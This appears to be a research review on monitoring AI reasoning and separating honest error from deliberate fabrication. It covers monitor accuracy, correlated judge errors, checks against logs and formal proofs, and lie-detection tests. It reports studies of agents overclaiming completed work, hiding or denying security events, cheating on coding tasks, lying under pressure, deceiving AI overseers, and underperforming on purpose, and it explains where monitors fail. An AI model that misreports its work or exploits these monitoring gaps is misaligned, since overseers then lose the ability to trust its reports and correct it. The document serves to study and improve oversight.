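| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 18% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 73% | 4% | 0.844 |

The monitor in the first row has the highest recall but is nearly useless, because it flagged almost everything. The two strongest models were much better than the rest, but each still passed about a quarter of the faulty solutions.

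The researchers then gave the monitors the correct final answer, told them it was correct, and warned them that a right answer can follow from bad reasoning. Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.796. When the prompt presented the same answer as an unverified suggestion, the average was 0.712.

About a third of this apparently large improvement in checking reasoning came from fewer false alarms on sound solutions, where the average rate fell from 34.5% to 24.3%. The rest came from higher recall on solutions with wrong answers, where the average rose by 0.299. On the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite a false step, recall changed by −0.083 (95% confidence interval −0.196 to +0.030). Because the interval includes zero, the study doesn't establish that the reference answer did harm there, but it found no sign of a gain.

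A monitor could get the same kind of improvement without reading any reasoning, for example by flagging every solution whose final answer differs from the reference answer.

1. It flags all 83 solutions with wrong answers and none of the 24 with right answers and a false step. Its recall is 83 / 107, or 0.776.
2. It passes all 130 sound solutions, so it raises no false alarms.
3. Its balanced accuracy is (0.776 + 1) / 2 = 0.888.

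This is higher than the best monitor's score without a reference answer, although the rule can't identify any faulty step. With the reference answer, the real monitors also got better at naming the exact step, but by less, from 26.1% of faulty solutions to 37.9%.

Most of the errors in the 24 right answers with a false step were harmless. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were too small to change the answer. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument. One was about fitting a mute to a violin, which lowers a resonance frequency. The model correctly answered "down" but argued from the resonance's amplitude instead of its frequency. A monitor for deliberate misconduct would need to do well on cases like these two, where an unacceptable process leads to an acceptable result, but two cases are far too few to measure that.

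The study also can't show whether coherent errors were harder to catch than muddled ones, because the researchers dropped the coherence ratings after the pilot, where 92.2% of them were the same.

### Swapping the reference answer

Wrong-answer solutions might differ from the others in ways that affect the monitors, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment that changed only the reference answer. They used 82 solutions with wrong answers and seven of the monitors, leaving out Kimi K3 because its randomness setting is fixed. They gave the monitors each solution's own wrong answer in place of the correct one and described it as known to be correct.

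When monitors were given a false reference answer, the share of faulty solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. The share fell for all seven monitors, and greater general ability did not prevent the drop. Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a reference answer and 19% with the false one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84% and 27%.

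The false answer led monitors to pass flawed solutions even when monitors had already located the error. In 177 cases, a monitor working without a reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. Monitors passed two of these solutions when given the true answer and 98 when given the false one.

The reverse swap led the monitor to report errors that didn't exist. For 50 sound solutions, the researchers supplied a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 0.580. In 83% of the new alarms, the monitor marked a particular step in the middle of the solution as wrong, although the labels listed no false step there, rather than just reporting that the final answers differed.

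It is reasonable for a monitor to trust the reference answer it is given if such answers are usually right, but a high score under these conditions shouldn't be taken as evidence that the monitor can check an argument. Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Of 99 exam questions that the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. A judge given no reference answer could fail in a similar way if it solves the problem itself and makes the same mistake as the model it is checking. Yeadon and colleagues didn't test this, but it would be a natural way for a coherent error to go undetected.

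They recommend that evaluations include a condition without the reference answer and report results separately for wrong answers and for right answers with faulty reasoning. The scores without a reference answer are the relevant ones for an operator, since a monitor in use rarely has the right answer.

### Step-level benchmarks

Other benchmarks score a judge on every step. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon study published in August, used two of them. Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions to advanced competition mathematics problems, in which human annotators marked about four of every nine steps as wrong. DeltaBench contains 1,236 long traces on science, coding and general reasoning.

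The score is balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps that the judge flags (R) with the share of sound steps that it passes (S):

Balanced F1 = 2 × R × S / (R + S)

A judge that flags everything has an S of 0 and scores 0. The table gives the results for Hard2Verify, out of 100. In a jury, several models review the solution separately and then debate the faults they found.

| Judge | Balanced F1 on Hard2Verify |
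|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
| Five leading models as a jury, including GPT-5.4 | 84.4 |
| Five small and medium open models as a jury | 80.8 |

Opus 4.6 scored lower mainly because it missed errors. When it flagged a step, it was right 82% of the time, but it found only 62.5% of the wrong steps. On DeltaBench, which was much harder, Opus 4.6 scored 58.4, and a jury of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 61.5, about level with GPT-5.4. The study didn't include Fable 5, the best monitor in the physics experiment, so the best current scores may be higher.

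Three copies of one model also did well on Hard2Verify, scoring 82.3 compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. Repeated answers from one model are poor evidence that the answer is right, but repeated checks helped here because each run overlooked different faults. Collecting every fault that any juror reported gave most of the benefit. Counting only faults that a majority of jurors reported lowered recall to between 38% and 63%. A jury can therefore make up for oversights that vary from run to run, but not for a false step that every copy accepts every time.

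The researchers also had a jury of four open models review 1,920 solutions by the model Nemotron 3 Super to problems from the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. The jury found at least one fault in 372 of the 384 solutions with wrong answers (97%) and in 505 of the 1,536 with right answers (33%). Nobody checked these verdicts by hand, so some of the 505 may be false alarms and others may contain real faults that didn't make the answer wrong. The most common self-checking failure by far was reasoning at length from a false premise without ever correcting it, and the jury rated nearly all of these faults as fatal.

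The jury's explanations of the faults helped somewhat. When Nemotron retried the flagged problems, it got 76.2% right with the explanations and 71.2% with only the step numbers.

Judges are much less reliable at identifying flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, an expert reviewed 15 steps that a judge had flagged in such solutions, and only seven were real errors. The judge and an automatic arithmetic check together found 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions.

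*C2-Faith* (2026) suggests why judges miss some altered steps. The researchers altered steps in reasoning traces and compared what a judge, o4-mini, wrote when it caught the change and when it missed it. Steps with fractions, roots and sums were overrepresented among the altered steps it caught, and steps phrased as procedure ("let", "substitute", "just need") were overrepresented among those it missed. When it missed a change, it tended to write that the step "directly follows". The judge seems to have checked what it could calculate and accepted other steps if they sounded plausible. If this pattern is general, a false premise in ordinary prose, such as a claim about what a folder contains, would be harder to catch than a false sum.

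### When a trace makes the judge worse

A reasoning trace gives a judge more information, which should help, but it is also an argument for its own conclusion. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, measured the trace's effect by asking judges to assess the same answers with and without it. The table covers 500 answers that the small model Qwen3-8B gave to factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were right. The table converts the published figures into shares of the wrong answers and of the right ones.

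| Judge | Wrong answers passed: answer only | Wrong answers passed: with trace | Right answers rejected: answer only | Right answers rejected: with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weakest judge did much worse when it read the trace, passing nearly every answer. The strongest judge caught far more wrong answers but also rejected almost half of the right ones, so it had become more suspicious as well as more discerning. Every judge, including the strongest, became more likely to pass answers when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces. Tu and colleagues attribute this to traces that look plausible and well organised even when they are wrong.

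One example is a question about who the girl is in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". In its trace, the model first put the song on the wrong album, then built a consistent story around a fan called Amanda Kessel. The right answer is Lisa Stelly. A judge that doesn't know the answer can't check the story's starting point, and nothing later conflicts with it.

The odds formula from the section on repeated answers can describe this effect. Suppose a judge that sees only the answer puts the odds that it is right at 1 to 2, and rejects it. The judge then reads a fluent trace. If it treats fluent traces as three times as likely with right answers as with wrong ones, the odds become 3 to 2 and it passes the answer. But if the model's traces are equally fluent whether its answers are right or wrong, fluency isn't evidence that the answer is right, so the true ratio is 1 and the odds should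 have stayed at 1 to 2.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Tu and colleagues added four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of each trace, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. The answers didn't change, but the share of traces that GPT-4o passed fell from 48.6% to 18.4%, and the share that Qwen3-8B passed fell from 91% to 61%. Making all four sentences false lowered Qwen3-8B's pass rate further, to 47.6%, but raised GPT-4o's slightly, to 23.4%. Both judges reacted more to the interruption than to the falsehoods. Coherent but mistaken reasoning has no such interruptions, so it gets whatever credit judges give for smoothness.

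These judges had to give a verdict without reasoning first, and the strongest date from 2025. Current judges that work through the problem should do better. Biased reasoning can have a similar effect. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that a small monitor that judged correctly from the answer alone was sometimes misled by the trace, while a stronger monitor rarely was.

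An operator can guard against this by running the judge twice, once with the trace and once without, and sending the case to a person when the verdicts differ. This requires little more than a single check. It won't help when the judge also accepts the answer without the trace.

### The case for reading traces

Reading traces is still useful. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, a monitor that read the trace did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor, and asking them follow-up questions helped further. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, concludes that existing oversight techniques "largely work well". Taylor, writing in a personal capacity on LessWrong, thinks that overseers can usually catch current models that deliberately do bad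 things, for example by reading their reasoning.

These claims are mainly about misconduct, and the evidence for them is good. They don't conflict with the physics results, which concern honest mistakes. Korbak and colleagues call reading traces "not a panacea" and recommend it as an additional layer of safety. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system in which a model-based reviewer works alongside probes, investigative agents and human responders. If all the layers look for bad intent and none checks the facts, an honest mistake can pass every one.

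Monitors that read the reasoning may also become less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, including models' need to write things down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, likewise expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale. If a model takes a false step without writing it down, a judge looking for errors can see only what followed from that step.

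## Checks against other models and outside evidence

A coherent trace contains nothing that contradicts its own conclusion, so the information that exposes the error usually has to come from somewhere else. A judge that shares the model's false belief will pass the trace however carefully it reads. The main question about any check is therefore whether it is likely to fail on the same items as the model. (The model's own internal activity is a partial exception, since probes on it caught some self-consistent errors.)

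| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | The question, and sometimes the first model's answer | A new answer, or a score for the first one | One more run | Both models make the same error |
| Retrieval | The claim, as a search query | Documents | Searching and reading | The source is wrong, or the model overlooks the passage |
| Execution | Code, a command or a measurement | A result the model didn't write | Machine time, sometimes side effects | The test contains the same mistake |
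| Record of actions | The agent's report and its log | A list of mismatches | Little, once logging is in place | The log accurately records a misguided action |
| Formal proof | A formal statement and its proof | Accept or reject | Days of work for a long argument | The statement doesn't say what its author meant |
| Fresh instance | One piece of evidence, without the earlier reasoning | A new judgement | One short run per item | The same weights make the same mistake |

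### A second model reads the answer

Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5 14B's self-consistent errors, and took this as a sign that models rarely share such errors. They therefore built a cross-model probe, which adds a second model's internal activity to the usual check.

1. The original model, M, answers the question.
2. A probe reads M's internal activity and gives an error score, s(M).
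3. A second model, the verifier V, takes in the question and M's answer without writing anything. A separate probe reads V's activity and gives a score, s(V).
4. The final score is a weighted average:

Score = (1 − λ) × s(M) + λ × s(V)

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the researchers chose the value that worked best on a separate set of questions. If M's probe gives 0.2, V's gives 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the final score is 0.55.

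The verifier raised the average AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on a different set of questions, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same set. The gains on errors that vary were about half as large.

Much of the improvement may come from the verifier's greater knowledge rather than from using a different model. When Tan's team checked Qwen2.5 7B's answers to science questions, the best weight on the verifier (λ) was 0.85 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1 for Qwen2.5 72B, so the final score used little or nothing from the original model. Small verifiers separate the two explanations better. M's own probe scored 0.825. Adding a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size instead raised it to 0.845. Using a different model family seems to help, but the difference is only about 0.01 on one set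 of questions.

The method takes little compute because the verifier reads the answer once, whereas methods that sample and compare answers from both models need 10 to 20 extra answers per question. But it requires probes trained on answers already marked right or wrong, and access to the verifier's internal activity. It doesn't require access to the original model if λ is 1, so an operator could in principle check a closed model's answers with an open verifier.

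*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids the training. It measures the probability that the second model assigns to the words of the first model's answer, and treats an answer with very low probability as a likely error. A popular misconception would probably pass, since both models would assign it a high probability.

### How often different models make the same error

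Other studies suggest that the overlap between models is much larger than 9.6%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often in their errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

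Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found a similar trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

Similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.9 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Goel's team also found that judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy.

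Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

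These findings are compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because the percentages have different denominators. Kim and colleagues calculated theirs out of only the questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues calculated theirs out of all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly.

1. Model A makes a self-consistent error on 100 questions.
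2. Model B answers 70 of them correctly and gets 30 wrong.
3. On 18 of those 30, B's usual answer is the same wrong answer as A's. This is 60%, as in Kim and colleagues' study.
4. B repeats that answer on every run for only 10 of the 18. This is 10% of the original 100, close to Tan and colleagues' figure.

If an operator asked B to answer each question once, B would confirm roughly 18% of A's stable errors.

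The question format also affects how often two models make the same error. Tan's questions allowed any answer, so two models could be wrong in many different ways. Multiple-choice questions leave only a few wrong options, and Hossain and colleagues' judges had just one. Tan's figure comes from a single pair of older models of very different sizes, so current models of equal ability may share more of their stable errors.

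Multiple-choice tests can also hide shared failures, because some models will guess correctly. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 open-ended mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on 17 of them (5.2%). The rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models was about 2.3%. A vote among these models could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of the problems. A check that only has to detect errors might do better, since models that fail on the same problem need not give the same wrong answer. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) explains that wrong answers from models with unrelated errors tend to differ, while resampling one model tends to repeat its mistake.

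### How much a second check adds

Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a first check misses 20 of the wrong ones. A second check, used alone, also misses 20% of errors.

- If the two checks fail independently, the second misses 20% of the remaining 20 errors, which leaves 4.
- If half of the first check's misses have a cause that also defeats the second, those 10 errors all get through. The second check misses 20% of the other 10, which is 2, so 12 remain.

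In general, if both checks miss a share m of errors when used alone and a share s of the misses is common to both, the share that passes both is

m × [s + (1 − s) × m]

With m = 0.2, this gives 0.04 when s is 0, so the second check cuts undetected errors by 80%. When s is 0.5, it gives 0.12, a cut of only 40%. More checks with the same blind spot would still miss the 10 shared errors.

For two checks that fail equally often, s is the same as the correlation between their failures. Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.56 is therefore slightly worse than the half-shared case, although they measured wrong choices between two responses, which isn't quite the same as missed errors. They also convert the correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

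Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For the three leading judges, this is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4.

A weaker check can therefore be better if its failures are unrelated to those of the first. In the example, a check that independently misses 40% of errors would leave 8 of the 20, fewer than the 12 left by the stronger check, whose failures partly overlap with the first's. But independence isn't enough. Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled Hossain and colleagues' effective number, but on one set of questions the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading judges alone.

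In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The study is small, and the raw outputs of the Claude reviews are missing.

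### Documents, tools and tests

Outside evidence is valuable mainly because a model's training didn't produce it. A gazetteer that lists Canberra as Australia's capital is unaffected by whatever led a model to favour Sydney. Documents can still be wrong, and a page that another model wrote may repeat the same misconception.

Even when the right document is available, a model may not make good use of it. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested six leading models with the relevant evidence either easy to find or buried. Burying the evidence lowered accuracy for all six, by 4 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and by almost 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

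Tools bring a similar problem. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) studies agents that answer questions by running a simulator, and breaks each success into three steps. The agent must compute the right value (probability p), the value must appear in what the agent reads (probability s), and the agent must choose the matching answer (probability c).

Accuracy = p × s × c + share of right answers reached without seeing the value

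If three independent steps each succeed 90% of the time, all three succeed about 73% of the time. An operator who sees a wrong answer can use the log to find which step failed. If the agent had the right value but chose another, a better simulator won't help.

Running code also won't expose a mistake if the test relies on the same mistake. Suppose a model writes a calendar program using the rule that every fourth year is a leap year, then uses the same rule to write a test that checks that 29 February 1900 exists. The program passes, but 1900 wasn't a leap year. A test based on a published calendar would have caught the error.

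An agent that blames a failed test on a random glitch can check this by running the same test on an earlier version of the program that is known to work. If that version passes repeatedly and the new one keeps failing, a random glitch is a poor explanation.

### Checking the record of actions

An agent's log is often enough to check what the agent says it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files that fitted within the models' input limits. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent's tools had returned at least one line found in no other file.

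In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, its report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file. This comparison can be made without knowing whether an agent meant to mislead.

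The final state of the files can mislead as well. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces where a planted file had the same name as a software module, so that a program could load the planted code by mistake. This happened in 62 trials. Agents mentioned the security problem in only 13 of the final reports, and some of those falsely denied that the code had run. The code left a marker file when it ran, but in ten trials the marker was gone or overwritten by the end. The researchers had to match the agents' commands with an independent history of the files to establish what had happened.

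*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares an agent's plan, log and report by sorting the actions in each into the same six types. Only the log records what the agent did. But even a perfect match between log and report doesn't show that the agent was right, because the agent in the earlier example that mistook backups for temporary files could log and report the deletion accurately.

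### Formal proof

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. It rejects a persuasive but invalid argument, so the reader doesn't have to trust the argument's author. The reader still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant. If someone accidentally assumes that a number is both above and below zero, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion about that number, because no such number exists.

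An algebra paper from August 2026, *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories*, shows both the strength and the limit of formal proof. Enomoto (2026) developed most of the paper's proofs with AI models, and several independent AI reviews found no fault in the arguments for two of the cases. GPT-5.6 Sol then took eight days to translate almost the entire paper into Lean. The translation exposed gaps in both arguments, and the model repaired them.

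The first Lean version still didn't prove the theorem in the paper. Two branches of the main result relied on extra assumptions that nobody had derived from the paper's own. Lean accepted the proofs because they were valid under those assumptions. Only a comparison with the manuscript revealed the problem, and further work removed the assumptions.

Models can help with that comparison, but they aren't yet reliable. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 197 mathematical claims paired with Lean versions, 110 of which didn't match. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7% of the pairs correctly. It found 81% of the mismatches, and 88% of the pairs it flagged were real mismatches. With a more structured prompt, it found 93% of the mismatches, but only 72% of the pairs it flagged were real ones.

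The answer key could also contain errors, because GPT-6 Astra proposed the labels and a person decided only the cases where Astra was unsure. If Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both from OpenAI, confidently made the same mistake, the benchmark would count Sol's mistake as a correct judgement.

### Fresh eyes

The easiest way to reduce dependence on earlier reasoning is to remove that reasoning. An operator can give one piece of evidence, such as the raw output of a command, to a new instance of the same model with a neutral question. The new instance has the same weights, but its context doesn't contain the earlier explanation. In the 2026 case of the model that attacked real systems, fresh instances judged the same evidence differently.

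Suppose an agent puts the odds that a network is simulated at 10 to 1. It then makes four independent observations, each three times as likely on a real network as on a simulated one. The odds should fall to 10/81, or about 1 to 8. If the agent dismisses each observation as a realistic detail of the simulation, the odds stay at 10 to 1. Fresh instances of the model that rate each observation separately could show how strongly the evidence favors a real network.

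Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that context alone can change a model's judgement of its own work. They had models write code and then rate whether it was correct. The ratings separated working code from faulty code with an AUROC of 0.89 when the model gave them in the same reply as the code, 0.92 in a follow-up turn, and 0.99 when the code appeared in a new conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and letting it reason for longer did not consistently remove the bias.

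Song found almost no benefit from a fresh session. Claude's combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was 28.6% in a new session and 27.1% in the original one, which is not a significant difference. The results may differ because Song planted the errors, so Claude was not reviewing its own mistakes. Khullar and colleagues found that the bias was strongest when models judged what they had just produced. Song's fresh reviewers also didn't see the original request, which may have made some errors harder to recognise.

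A fresh instance has the same weights, so it can't correct a belief stored in them. This may be why Tsui's models missed most of their own natural errors even when the errors were presented as the user's. Splitting up the evidence can also hide a pattern that appears only when someone reads several items together. The new instance may also lack a fact that justified the original conclusion, such as an operator's true statement that the network was a test. If the two instances disagree, the operator therefore still has to check the disputed fact against a source outside both runs, for example by asking whoever set up the network.

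## Tests that separate honest error from strategic fabrication

Whoever set up a network can confirm that an agent was wrong about it, but not whether the agent knew. An agent that falsely reports "All tests passed" may have misread the log or may be lying. To find out which, an investigator has to change something about the situation and see how the model responds.

### Why the text alone cannot settle it

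A model can write a deliberately false answer that looks sincere. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* describes models that answered harmful requests with instructions that sounded dangerous but contained subtle flaws. These answers fooled every output-based monitor in the study.

Reasoning traces reveal deception only some of the time. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend either an honest or a deceptive option in everyday dilemmas. Gemini 3 Flash then read traces by Gemma 3 27B, cut off before they revealed the decision, and predicted the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest and 53% of the time when it was deceptive. Gemini therefore caught about half of the deceptive recommendations with few false alarms, which is better than guessing, although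 the paper describes the 53% as chance. The other half followed traces that gave no clear warning. METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) adds that some deliberate underperformance probably can't be detected from transcripts at all.

Contradictions don't reliably distinguish honest error from fabrication either. Psychologists have found that inconsistency is a weak cue to lying in people. Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall suggested that this is because liars try to repeat their earlier story, while honest people reconstruct events from memory and change some details each time.

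### Between honest error and fabrication

Biased reasoning falls between honest error and strategic fabrication, because an agent that blames a failed test on a glitch may believe that explanation by the time it writes its report.

Another possibility is indifference to truth. In *On Bullshit* (2005), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished liars, who keep track of the truth in order to lead others away from it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. An agent would be indifferent in this sense if it wrote "All tests passed" regardless of what the log contained, because reports usually end that way.

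Whether a model admits failure can depend largely on chance in training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. Across 20 repeats of the training, the models solved 34% to 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. They falsely claimed success after 9% to 28% of failures. Splitting the same calculations into different batches, which changes how the hardware rounds numbers, was enough to vary the admission rate from 19% to 85%. Rounding differences are unlikely to give a model a motive to deceive, so a false claim of success may be a habit that training never corrected.

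A habit can also reliably mislead people without any plan. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda compare an opossum that plays dead by instinct with a poker player who bluffs because of what an opponent will believe. They reserve "strategic deception" for behaviour like the poker player's. A model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice is probably closer to the opossum.

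In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) studied false answers that conflict with information inside the model. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to infer the gender of 400 bloggers from their writing, and it was wrong 29% of the time. From further samples, they selected 34 answers that were persuasive but wrong. A probe on the model's internal activity recovered the right gender in 74% of these cases. The probe had been trained on the bloggers' real genders, so this result shows that the information was present, but not that the model believed it. When Africa and Pfau trained models on false answers of this kind, dishonesty on unrelated tasks barely increased.

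### What it means for a model to believe something

Every test below relies on some idea of what the model believes, but researchers disagree about what counts as a belief. Smith and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps to predict what the system does, so behaviour is the evidence for a belief. Others require an internal structure that represents the believed proposition, in which case behaviour is only indirect evidence and a probe might be more direct.

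The definitions classify the same sentence differently. If an operator tells a model to be a flat-earther, the model may say that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues count this as a lie in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) because it contradicts the model's "default belief", which is what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. Smith and colleagues think the statement may be closer to fiction. Ren and colleagues leave obvious role-play out of their benchmark.

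A model's behavior can also reveal its beliefs. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained models to believe that the user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. One of these models still used the feminine forms *allée* and *contente* when it translated the user's sentence into French. Such behavior is stronger evidence than the answer to another direct question, because a model that hides a belief may not hide its effects on other tasks.

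### Test 1: ask for the belief in a neutral setting

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark around this comparison. It has 1,500 examples, each about a fact such as the US poverty rate in 2020.

1. The model answers a prompt that gives it a reason to lie about the fact. A second model extracts its statement, S.
2. The researchers ask about the same fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the replies agree, they are the model's belief, B. If not, the model has no belief.
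3. If S differs from B, the model lied. A separate comparison of B with the truth measures accuracy.

| Neutral belief | Statement under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | Honest and accurate |
| True | False | Lie, although the belief is accurate |
| False | The same falsehood | Honest but inaccurate |
| None | Anything | Not counted as a lie |

If a model sincerely believes a coherent error, that error belongs in the third row. Among ten well-known models from early 2025 or earlier, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to lie more often (0.60). *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes six ways the benchmark applies pressure, such as asking the model to stand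 by a falsehood it has already told.

In the running example, the investigator would give the log to a fresh instance and ask how many tests failed. If the fresh instance also answers "none", the report probably came from an honest misreading. If it finds the failure, the original agent could have known about it, but may have overlooked it in a long session.

The comparison assumes that the belief stays the same in both settings, which isn't always true. Llama's Arctic fox error, for example, came after an instruction to be accurate, which gave the model no reason to lie. Smith and colleagues found that after a prompt told Gemini it was Qwen, a different model, Gemini did not easily give up the claim. They think the prompt really changed its belief.

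Role-play is another problem. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must reassure the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions ("I snap to attention"), as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked who would write prompts like those in MASK, Gemini often named an AI safety researcher.

### Test 2: vary the incentive or the audience

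In one test, the investigator keeps the log the same but changes what the agent gains from a good report or who will read it. Honest misreadings should be equally common in every version. Fabrication should become more common when the agent gains more from it or when the reader is less likely to check.

Yuan and colleagues varied the incentive to lie in steps. In one dilemma, a manager praises the user for a colleague's work, and telling the truth costs the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. Models tended to become less honest as the raise got larger. *Do models lie more to other models* varied the audience and found that GPT-5 was significantly more willing to deceive an AI overseer than a human one.

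Evaluators can also vary what the audience believes. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out to play. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. An agent that repeats "All tests passed" to a reader who already has the log may also be acting from habit.

The investigator has to run each version many times, because asking the model what it would do is a poor substitute. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did on nine evaluations and found a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour about as well (0.28). In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the shortcuts that models said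 they would take were weakly related to how often they cheated on coding tasks (a correlation of 0.30, p = 0.27). Three of the models cheated in 264 runs and clearly explained the problem to the user in 27% of them.

This test doesn't separate fabrication from biased reasoning, because incentives affect both. A prompt that mentions a reward may also make the model work faster and misread more. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in real use.

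### Test 3: check which side the errors fall on

If an agent misreads logs at random, it should sometimes report false failures as well as false passes. Errors that nearly always help the agent finish its task suggest bias or fabrication. If each error were equally likely to help or hinder the agent, the chance that at least nine of ten would help is 11/1,024, or about 1%.

But the two kinds are rarely equally likely. Suppose 95% of tests pass and the agent assumes a pass whenever the log is unclear. All its errors will be convenient, although it has no preference about the result. An evaluator can correct for this by reversing which result is convenient. For example, if the agent's task is to find a failing test, reporting a failure lets it finish early. A biased or lying agent should then report too many failures, while one that only assumes unclear logs mean a pass should still report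 too many passes.

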